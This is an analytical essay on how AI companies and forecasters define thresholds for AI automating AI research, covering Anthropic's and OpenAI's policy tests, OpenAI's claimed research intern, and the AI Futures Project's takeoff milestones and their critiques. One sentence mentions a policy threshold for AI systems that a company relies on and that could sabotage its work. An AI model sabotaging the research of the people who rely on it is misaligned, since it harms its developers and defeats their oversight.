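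To meet Anthropic's second test, effective compute for the world's most capable model would have to grow about 1,000-fold in one year, as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the earlier growth at about 35-fold a year, combining 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training. Two such years multiply effective compute by 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The 3-fold figure was an informal estimate. For computing power and algorithms alone, the equivalent threshold is about 140-fold.

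Anthropic also set an earlier checkpoint, which was whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If it couldn't, Anthropic would conclude that it had passed neither test.

The two tests differ greatly in difficulty. An AI could replace every junior researcher, yet progress might hardly speed up if senior researchers still had to wait for chips. Anthropic made the tests separate levels in March 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

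### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)".

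A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The first is being "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is causing "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is making a step like the one from its model o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

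OpenAI calls an excellent research agent a leading indicator and the pace of new model generations a lagging one. This makes sense because the agent has to make discoveries, and the company has to build models with them, before new generations arrive faster.

The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the lagging indicator comes too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress. That much progress would take about seven months at five times the 2024 pace. If three months count as "several", the indicator would come after 15 months' worth of progress, which is still a lot. The essay also criticizes OpenAI for never defining a generational improvement. This is a real gap, since a company decides for itself how much better a model must be before it gets a new name.

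In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 still contains a job test, but a much harder one. Models meet it only if they could replace the company's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" for no more than about five times what those people cost. Progress would probably speed up long before AI could replace every researcher, so the pace test is now more likely to be met first.

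The pace test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. Anthropic compares this rate with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of its models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, not from more staff or chips, so that the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

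According to the same document, the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty was whether to count a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress gets no faster. Suppose good ideas have become so scarce that people alone would make progress at half their old rate, and AI doubles that, restoring the old rate. AI has passed crossover on the counterfactual measure, because half of the progress would disappear without it, but Anthropic decided in July that such a case would not count. It reasoned that the trend might simply continue, with AI's help offsetting the growing scarcity of ideas.

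That rule is sensible for an alarm about runaway acceleration but a poor measure of how much research AI does, because a company could depend on AI for most of its progress without setting off the alarm. A separate threshold in the policy covers part of this gap by applying to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work, whatever the pace of progress.

Anthropic also warns that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one. If the rate of software progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55, the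 exponent Redwood Research uses, staff would have to work more than seven times as fast.

On the same assumptions, reaching OpenAI's fivefold pace would require nine years of software progress in one year, and staff working more than 50 times as fast. The exact figures depend on the exponent, but the two companies' pace tests are much further apart than their multipliers of two and five imply.

| Threshold | Job test | Pace test | What the company promised |
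|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Entry-level remote researcher | Two average years' progress in one | At least enough security to stop non-state attackers stealing the model |
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | None | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | Superhuman research scientist | A new generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
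| Anthropic, July 2026 | The entire research staff | Twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI | Delay development if it is clearly ahead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched |

Anthropic's 2026 promise has a large exception. When competitors are close behind, the company commits to waiting only if it has strong evidence that all of them can contain catastrophic risk, and then only until its own safeguards match theirs. It makes no such commitment if some of them are careless, because it thinks that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could determine how fast AI develops.

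### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

OpenAI announced its goals in a livestream in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He added that OpenAI might "totally fail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

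Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in the same livestream that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", so the job titles are loose comparisons. He has since distinguished the two goals mainly by how long the AI can work alone. He told Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, that the intern would handle tasks that would take a person a few days. The later system would work indefinitely, as people do, and would amount to a whole research lab in a data centre.

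Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, defines the automated researcher differently, as a system that would set its own research questions and need less supervision. The length of work an AI can do and its independence may well increase together, but they don't have to. An AI that spent three months carrying out somebody else's plan would look like a researcher by length of work but not by choice of questions. The reverse would be true of an AI that chose excellent experiments that each took an afternoon. This second AI might speed up research more, since choosing experiments is where research taste matters most.

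### OpenAI says the intern has arrived

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said it was making strong progress towards the second goal.

Much of the evidence concerned how heavily researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Some teams held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance at these fell, and one team stopped holding them.

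OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction, but it shows how weak the definition is. "Can carry out" sets no success rate and no limit on how much help the agent gets, so it could describe an agent that usually works alone or one that needs help every hour. An agent that needs help on tasks of a day or less will probably need more of it on tasks that take several days.

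The definition had also changed in one respect. In October 2025, Pachocki wanted the intern to handle complete pieces of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments, but the September definition covers only the first. The omission matters because OpenAI reported that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. However, Pachocki had already described tasks of a few days in the interview that Heaven published in March, so OpenAI did not come up with that part of the definition after seeing the results.

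### What an agent-workday is worth

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the 3.1 figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. It is easy to misread as a threefold speed-up. An agent that spends eight hours on a change nobody uses adds a full workday to the total.

A second OpenAI report, published on 18 November, allows a rough conversion. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent.

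If that means losing the people for the same three months, a team of ten would do about as well with six people and agents as with ten people and no agents. The agents would then replace four people, or two thirds of a person for each one who stayed. Dividing that by 5.7 makes an agent-workday worth about an eighth of a human one. The labour uplift would be at most 1.67, and probably less, because adding people helps less than speeding up the same people. People may find the hypothetical question hard to judge, but their answers imply a speed-up far below three or six times.

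The November report also gave success rates for agents working without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that the mix of tasks had changed. If researchers learn which requests always fail and stop making them, the success rate rises even if the agents have not improved.

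The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. An intern with that record would help some teams a lot and hinder others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

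### Companies that mark their own work

OpenAI chose the target, defined it, collected the data and decided that it had passed, as Gear Live (2026) objected the day after the announcement. A company that has promised something by a certain month has an obvious reason to choose a definition it can meet, though OpenAI's claim could still be true.

OpenAI disclosed enough for readers to discount some of its figures. An AI agent classified the tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI counted anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The number of experiments per person had reached a record, but so had the supply of chips to run them. OpenAI also argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The November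 report answered the most important question left open in September, how often agents succeed alone, but outsiders would need to see the tasks to check the AI's grading.

OpenAI gains prestige by announcing an intern, but it has an incentive not to announce that a model has reached the Critical threshold, because it would then have to stop developing that model. It could therefore apply a looser standard to the intern than to the threshold, even though both concern how well its AI does research. OpenAI's September post did not relate the intern to either the High or the Critical level of self-improvement. An intern sounds junior to the "mid-career" engineer of the High level, but an AI that does several-day tasks for every researcher could plausibly qualify as both. According to the essay on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside group had evaluated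 when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its judgements. In February 2026 it concluded that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. A pace test is meant to detect such a speedup.

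However, Anthropic's policy guarantees a full external review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly decides that one has not, no external review of that decision is guaranteed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review regardless.

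Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration is already in dispute. In early November 2026, the company wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's latest assessment of the company that it had already crossed it.

The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes a test that leaves less to the company's judgment. OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that its models could succeed half of the time at tasks that take a person two months. This would be easier to check than a change in the pace of progress, and it could trigger a halt before any acceleration. But the test would again measure what an AI can do instead of the pace of progress, and an AI that passed might still spend most of its time waiting for chips.

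## Superhuman coder, superhuman AI researcher, superintelligent AI researcher

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe their thresholds by the job an AI could do, without specifying how many copies of it must run or how fast they must work. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gave numbers for both. Its four milestones run from an AI that excels at coding to one that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking.

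### The four definitions

| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in any researcher's area of expertise. |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The AI can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same requirements for speed and number of agents. |
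| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | The AI is vastly better at research than the best human. Its lead over an SAR is twice an SAR's lead over an automated version of the company's median researcher. The requirements for speed and number stay the same. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At every cognitive task, the AI's lead over the best human professional is twice that professional's lead over the median one in the field. |

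Suppose a company has 500 research engineers. To have a superhuman coder, it must be able to run 15,000 agents on 5% of its chips, with each agent finishing in one day a task that takes the company's best engineer 30 working days. If the work divided up perfectly, the agents would write as much code as 450,000 copies of that engineer, or 900 copies for each engineer the company employs.

The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an agent doesn't have to think or type 30 times as fast. The figure of 500 engineers is how many the company would have employed without automation, so laying people off doesn't reduce the number of agents required. The company can still get closer to the milestone by buying chips. If its AI meets the speed requirement but 5 per cent of its chips can run only 7,500 of the required 15,000 agents, doubling its computing power makes the same AI a superhuman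 coder.

The table's definition of the superhuman coder comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). In the companion takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland count "human researchers" instead of research engineers, and compare each agent with the "top coder". If the company also employs 300 research scientists, their wording could raise the requirement to 24,000 agents. Neither definition requires research taste, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation uses the 25th percentile.

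The leads in the last two definitions are ratios. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, a superintelligent AI researcher's work must be worth 16 times the best researcher's.

### How a hundredfold speed-up in coding became fivefold

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave coding its own milestone because they expected AI to master implementing experiments before it mastered choosing them. In their main case, elite human scientists choose the experiments and manage large teams of agents that carry them out.

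They put the overall speed-up in coding at about 100. It has to be at least 30 by definition, and it should be higher because the agents outnumber the engineers and match the best of them. Waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would then limit the pace, as Amdahl's law predicts. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how far plentiful code would help the company get around those limits:

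| What changes | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| The company can concentrate its chips on one project at a time | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Agents catch bugs early and stop experiments that have already given their answer | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Experiments test more variables at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| The agents are copies of each other and share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

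Concentrating the chips has the largest effect. If a team that normally has a fifth of them were given all of them today, it might work only 1.5 times as fast, but if the code also took almost no time to write, it could work about five times as fast.

Multiplying the middles of these ranges gives about 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on an AI R&D progress multiplier of 5, which they called a guess. Their method may overestimate the multiplier. When they used it for the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, which they rejected. They also cite an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The employees' direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5, but their estimates for the separate effects multiplied to about 14. On the other hand, Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation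 for the superhuman coder leaves out any help it would give in choosing experiments.

### Multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland began with a company whose employees all work 30 times as fast on the same chips, so each has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. From their small polls on the value of compute, they inferred that this would cut progress to 22 per cent of what the extra speed would otherwise give, leaving a factor of about 7. (Their formula gives 26 per cent, and a factor of nearly 8.) They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved the product because copies lack diversity, which gave a final factor of 26.

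Adjusting the direct answers from the survey of five employees gave a second estimate, 24, and they chose 25 as their forecast. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5.

That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including 3.25 times from research taste alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, Kokotajlo and Lifland raised the multiplier from 25 to 250. For artificial superintelligence, they multiplied that by 8 to get 2,000.

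These figures rely on the assumption that research taste can go far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that differences between researchers remain large even at the top, with no sign of a ceiling. They speculate that a population a thousand or a million times as large as ours would include someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researcher. The best living researcher is unlikely to have reached the limit, but that doesn't show whether another tenfold improvement is possible with a fixed stock of chips.

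### More than a century of research in about a year

To turn the multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or extra computing power.

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, they considered four cases:

- **No gap (15 per cent).** The first superhuman coder already has the necessary research skills, or very nearly.
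- **New training tasks (25 per cent).** People have to build tasks that teach the missing skills, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs. This takes about two years.
- **Expensive training tasks (30 per cent).** The new tasks need much more compute, so people must first make training more efficient. This takes about five years.
- **New science (30 per cent).** The existing methods can't teach the missing skills, perhaps because they learn too slowly from limited data. This also takes about five years.

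If there is a gap, their median for crossing it is 4 years.

They derived the next step from the accumulated stock of research. Suppose 10 years of research at the 2025 pace are enough to automate the median researcher, and 5 more produce a superhuman AI researcher, so the stock grows 1.5-fold. The step from there to a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large on their scale, so the stock must grow by 1.5 squared, or 2.25-fold. That means going from 15 years of research to about 34, or 19 more years. The result is very sensitive to the assumed 5 years. If people needed 10 instead, the next step would take them 60 years.

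Similar reasoning gave a median of 95 years for the final step, to artificial superintelligence, with an 80 per cent interval from 2.4 years to a million years.

The multiplier rises exponentially as research advances through each step. If people alone would need *H* years, and the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂, the step takes

*H* × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) / (*m*₁ × ln(*m*₂/*m*₁))

For the first step, *H* is 4 and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, so the formula gives 4 × 0.8 / (5 × 1.609), or about 0.4 years.

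| Step | People alone | Multiplier | Time by the formula | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The simulated median for the first step is lower partly because the simulation includes the 15 per cent chance of no gap, which reduces the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4.

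Under the formula, AI would do 118 years of human research in about ten months. Most of the speed-up comes from the higher multipliers, which have the least evidence. If the multiplier reached 25 and stayed there, the same three steps would take about five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation included uncertainty about the human-only times but not about the multipliers. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

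### Two ways to forecast the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the first superhuman coder in two ways, with help from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

Their simpler method extrapolates the trend in AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR had found that the best public model in early 2025 succeeded 80 per cent of the time at coding tasks that take people 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks on such tasks. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years, mainly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

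The horizon had recently been doubling about every 4.5 months. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or six years at that pace. But Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, which would cut the total to about three years. The model then shortens the estimate to account for AI's growing help with research, and adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough.

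The other method starts with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best people on it, and then how long it would take to overcome the differences between the benchmark and real work. For example, AI would have to handle codebases of half a million lines and do without the automatic tests that check whether its code works.

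| Median forecast for the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Time horizon, revised May 2025 | 2029 | – | – |
| Benchmark and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 | – | – |

The *AI 2027* story has a superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than any of the overall medians. That date didn't come from the models. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said he and his coauthors finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late in the project, when changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing between milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

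### titotal's critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. The forecasters replied that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, disputing most of the criticisms but conceding several errors.

The most serious error was in the code that estimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. When titotal ran the model backwards, it gave multipliers below 1 for past years, which would mean AI had slowed research down. The model's multiplier started at 1.1, reached 3.06 halfway through, and ended at 8.5, Lifland's estimate for the superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to apply exponential growth only to the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The mistake made the median date about nine months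 earlier.

titotal also attacked the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many fit into 45 months, wherever the trend starts. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that began at 15 minutes. The forecasters replied that a much less capable AI should also start with a slower doubling time, since the difficulty of each doubling depends on what the AI can already do. That answers the thought experiment, but the date still depends heavily on the choice of 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the infinite horizon would come after 90 months.

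The forecasters give two arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a trend that doubles at a constant rate never reaches infinity. Long tasks also rely on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a 1,000-year project should need little more skill to manage a 2,000-year one. Lifland came to think he should have given this kind of growth more than a 45 per cent chance.

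Both arguments are reasonable, but they mostly concern long horizons. Lifland suspects the effect becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, and he concedes that his curve is probably too steep for short tasks. The past data can't show which curve is right, because very different curves fit it about equally well, as titotal showed and the forecasters agreed.

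They also conceded some smaller points. A widely shared graph of the time horizon in *AI 2027* did not come from the model, and the code that drew it had a separate bug. One of their published arguments for faster-than-exponential growth was flawed, and they had combined the parts of the RE-Bench method badly. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

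titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little empirical or conceptual support. Lifland answered that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone considering law school has to make some assumption about how soon AI will transform the profession, and he thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. I would go only part of the way with him here: a model can expose assumptions to criticism without adding much evidence for its date, and this one was more useful in the first way. 

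### Newman's argument from bottlenecks

Steve Newman, who writes the technology blog Second Thoughts, mainly criticized the takeoff. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he pointed out that the forecast multiplies many guesses together, so the result deserves less confidence than any single guess. He also argued that AI research involves far more than designing and running experiments, including collecting and cleaning data, building evaluations and managing training runs, and that some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest.

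By Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 2,000 is possible only if such exceptions make up no more than 0.05 per cent of the work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued that better-chosen experiments could compensate for slow implementation. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but that real research involves many different activities, and choosing experiments well won't make up for every activity that is done poorly.

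Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave a better answer in the comments. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the best researcher's whole job, including any task that would otherwise be a bottleneck. If an AI's poor data cleaning slows research down, it isn't yet a superhuman AI researcher. Even a task that can't be divided among many workers would go 30 times as fast, because each agent is 30 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt thought the serious constraint was compute for experiments, and that Newman had said too little about it.

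Newman accepted the point about definitions in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but now expected the milestones themselves to take longer to reach. His objection therefore applies to the human-only times rather than the multipliers. Four years may be enough to teach a superhuman coder to choose experiments, but too short if it must also learn every other activity that could hold up research. Greenblatt himself suspected that the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel, but he still expected a somewhat slower takeoff overall.

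Newman had also warned that complicated projects usually take longer than planned. Kokotajlo considered this a reasonable criticism of their dates for the early milestones. Lifland gave it less weight because his own forecasts had erred in the other direction. Three years earlier, his median date for AGI had been around 2060, and by 2025 it was about 2031.

In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman asked what a 2,500-fold speed-up would involve. A company might choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half its experiments, and use a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. Each of these gains would be a remarkable achievement, and they multiply to 2,500.

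He also doubted that AI could become superhuman at everything without experience outside the laboratory. Waymo, the self-driving car company, once rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco and found that its idle cars honked at each other in the middle of the night. Its engineers apparently hadn't anticipated this in years of development. An AI that must learn business strategy or medicine within months would have little time for such discoveries. This objection applies mostly to the last step, to AI that is superhuman at everything, because a superintelligent AI researcher needs to be good only at AI research.

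### Coding first, one scale of skill and a fixed stock of chips

The series places coding before the rest of research, but its definitions make that order less certain. A superhuman coder has to handle projects that would take people months. Lifland pointed out in his exchange with Newman that such projects are often vague and offer few intermediate results that a computer can check. He therefore expected AI to automate coding only shortly before other tasks that require judgement. If he is right, the superhuman coder is a harder milestone than its name suggests, and the gap to the superhuman AI researcher may be small. Research taste could also come first, and the series has no name for an AI that chooses brilliant experiments but writes mediocre code, even though such an AI could transform a laboratory.

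Kokotajlo and Lifland measure research skill on a single scale, calibrated to one company's staff. If the company's best researcher is worth four median ones, a superintelligent AI researcher must be 16 times as good as the best. At a company that hires only top researchers, the best might be worth two median ones, and an AI four times as good as the best would qualify. A single scale also can't describe an AI that interprets results far better than any person but rarely has an original idea.

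The takeoff calculation assumes that computing power stays fixed once the superhuman coder arrives. This is mildly cautious for a takeoff of about a year, since a company would probably add chips during that time, but it distorts slower takeoffs much more. The forecast gives at least a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100, but that result depends on nobody adding to the 2027 supply of chips for more than 70 years.

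## From superhuman coder to automated coder: the revisions of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project stopped using the superhuman coder as its main coding milestone and adopted an easier one, the automated coder (AC). Working alone, an automated coder is as productive as all of a company's human coders would be without AI. Like the superhuman coder, it may use 5 per cent of the company's computing power, but it doesn't have to run 30 copies for every engineer or work 30 times as fast as the best of them.

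In the earlier example of a company with 500 research engineers, the required coding output has fallen at least 900-fold. The AI Futures Project gave one brief explanation, in a footnote saying that the new milestone has "a weaker efficiency requirement". That seems a good enough reason, because an AI that could do all of a company's coding at twice human speed would end the company's dependence on human coders, yet fall far short of the April 2025 definition.

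The weaker requirement also makes the milestone less useful for predicting what happens next. Kokotajlo and Lifland could estimate a fivefold speed-up in research from the superhuman coder because its definition specified a large amount of coding labour. But the effect of an automated coder depends on how far it exceeds the minimum requirement.

### Research taste, standard deviations and remote jobs

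The forecasters also revised the later milestones and added one for work in general. They imagine each AI arriving in the present day, so a company's later hiring or chip purchases shouldn't affect whether the AI qualifies.

| Milestone | Definition from December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | With 1 per cent of the company's compute, its research taste matches that of a staff who are all as skilled as the top researcher. It must also be an automated coder. |
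| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Its lead over the top researcher, in standard deviations, is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one. It has the same compute limits and must also be an automated coder. |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the US. |
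| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | It could do the same jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. |

The definition of the superhuman AI researcher no longer includes thirtyfold requirements either. The AI researcher gets less compute for research taste than for coding because companies currently spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on writing code.

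To measure a superintelligent AI researcher, the forecasters imagine drawing unlimited researchers from whatever process produced the company's staff, for instance by sampling parallel Earths. They find the AI's percentile in that population and convert it into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 740 exceeds, a superintelligent AI researcher is 9 above it, a level that about one in nine quintillion would exceed.

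The April 2025 version used ratios instead. The two versions agree if each standard deviation multiplies the value of a researcher's work by the same amount. Nobody can check whether that pattern continues so far beyond the human range, so the new definition is more precise but no easier to test.

TED-AI is the closest of these milestones to Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker. It must be able to do any 10 per cent of the jobs at once, rather than all of them, using half of the country's AI computing power. The test requires less than its name suggests, because an AI could automate a job without matching the top experts in it. AI researchers also hold far less than 5 per cent of US remote jobs, so an AI could pass this test without being able to do AI research.

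### Two statements of the automated coder

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, defines a company as having an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This is close to the December definition. A company choosing between laying off its engineers and giving up AI is choosing which will work alone, so if it cares only about coding output, it will keep whichever produces more. The definitions can still give different answers because of costs. An AI that needs 20 per cent of the company's chips to match the engineers fails the December test, but the company might prefer to give it the chips and save the salaries.

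Suppose the engineers alone would finish 100 projects a year, the AI alone would finish 110, and together they finish 400. If the AI stays within its 5 per cent of compute, it meets the December definition. It also meets the April one, because output would fall by 300 projects without the AI and by 290 without the engineers. Yet those 290 projects are almost three quarters of the company's output. This could happen if the AI wrote excellent code but sometimes misunderstood what a project was for, and wasted weeks when nobody corrected it.

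So a company could have an automated coder and still have very good reasons to employ engineers. Neither definition requires that people have nothing left to add, though the December announcement describes the milestone as "full automation of coding", which is easy to read that way.

### A choice no company faces

A reader of the April update objected that the layoff is a "purely hypothetical decision". The reader argued that any company that gave up either its engineers or its AI while its rivals kept both would fall badly behind, so even a real experiment might not settle which loss was worse. The reader also described a spectrum, from a company that layoffs would ruin to one that has already laid off its engineers because they weren't worth their pay, and asked where on it the milestone lies. One of the forecasters acknowledged these weaknesses in the discussion on the AI Futures Project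 blog and asked for a better idea, saying that the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

The reply is candid but leaves the measurement problem unsolved, because outsiders would have to estimate two losses that no company is likely to suffer. The wording does answer the question about the spectrum, since it places the milestone at the point where the two losses are equal, however large both are.

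Another reader suggested watching for the point where spending on AI approaches spending on engineers' salaries. Accountants could measure that, and it would show how much a company values AI, but not whether the AI could work alone. A company might spend as much on AI as on engineers because each makes the other more productive.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, separated these possibilities more clearly in a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She asks what would happen to a field's output without its people, and names three points:

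- **Adequacy.** Machines can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity.** Losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy.** Removing the people would increase output.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without people to work with them. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person who teams up with a chess program can avoid weakening the program's play only by deferring to it on every move.

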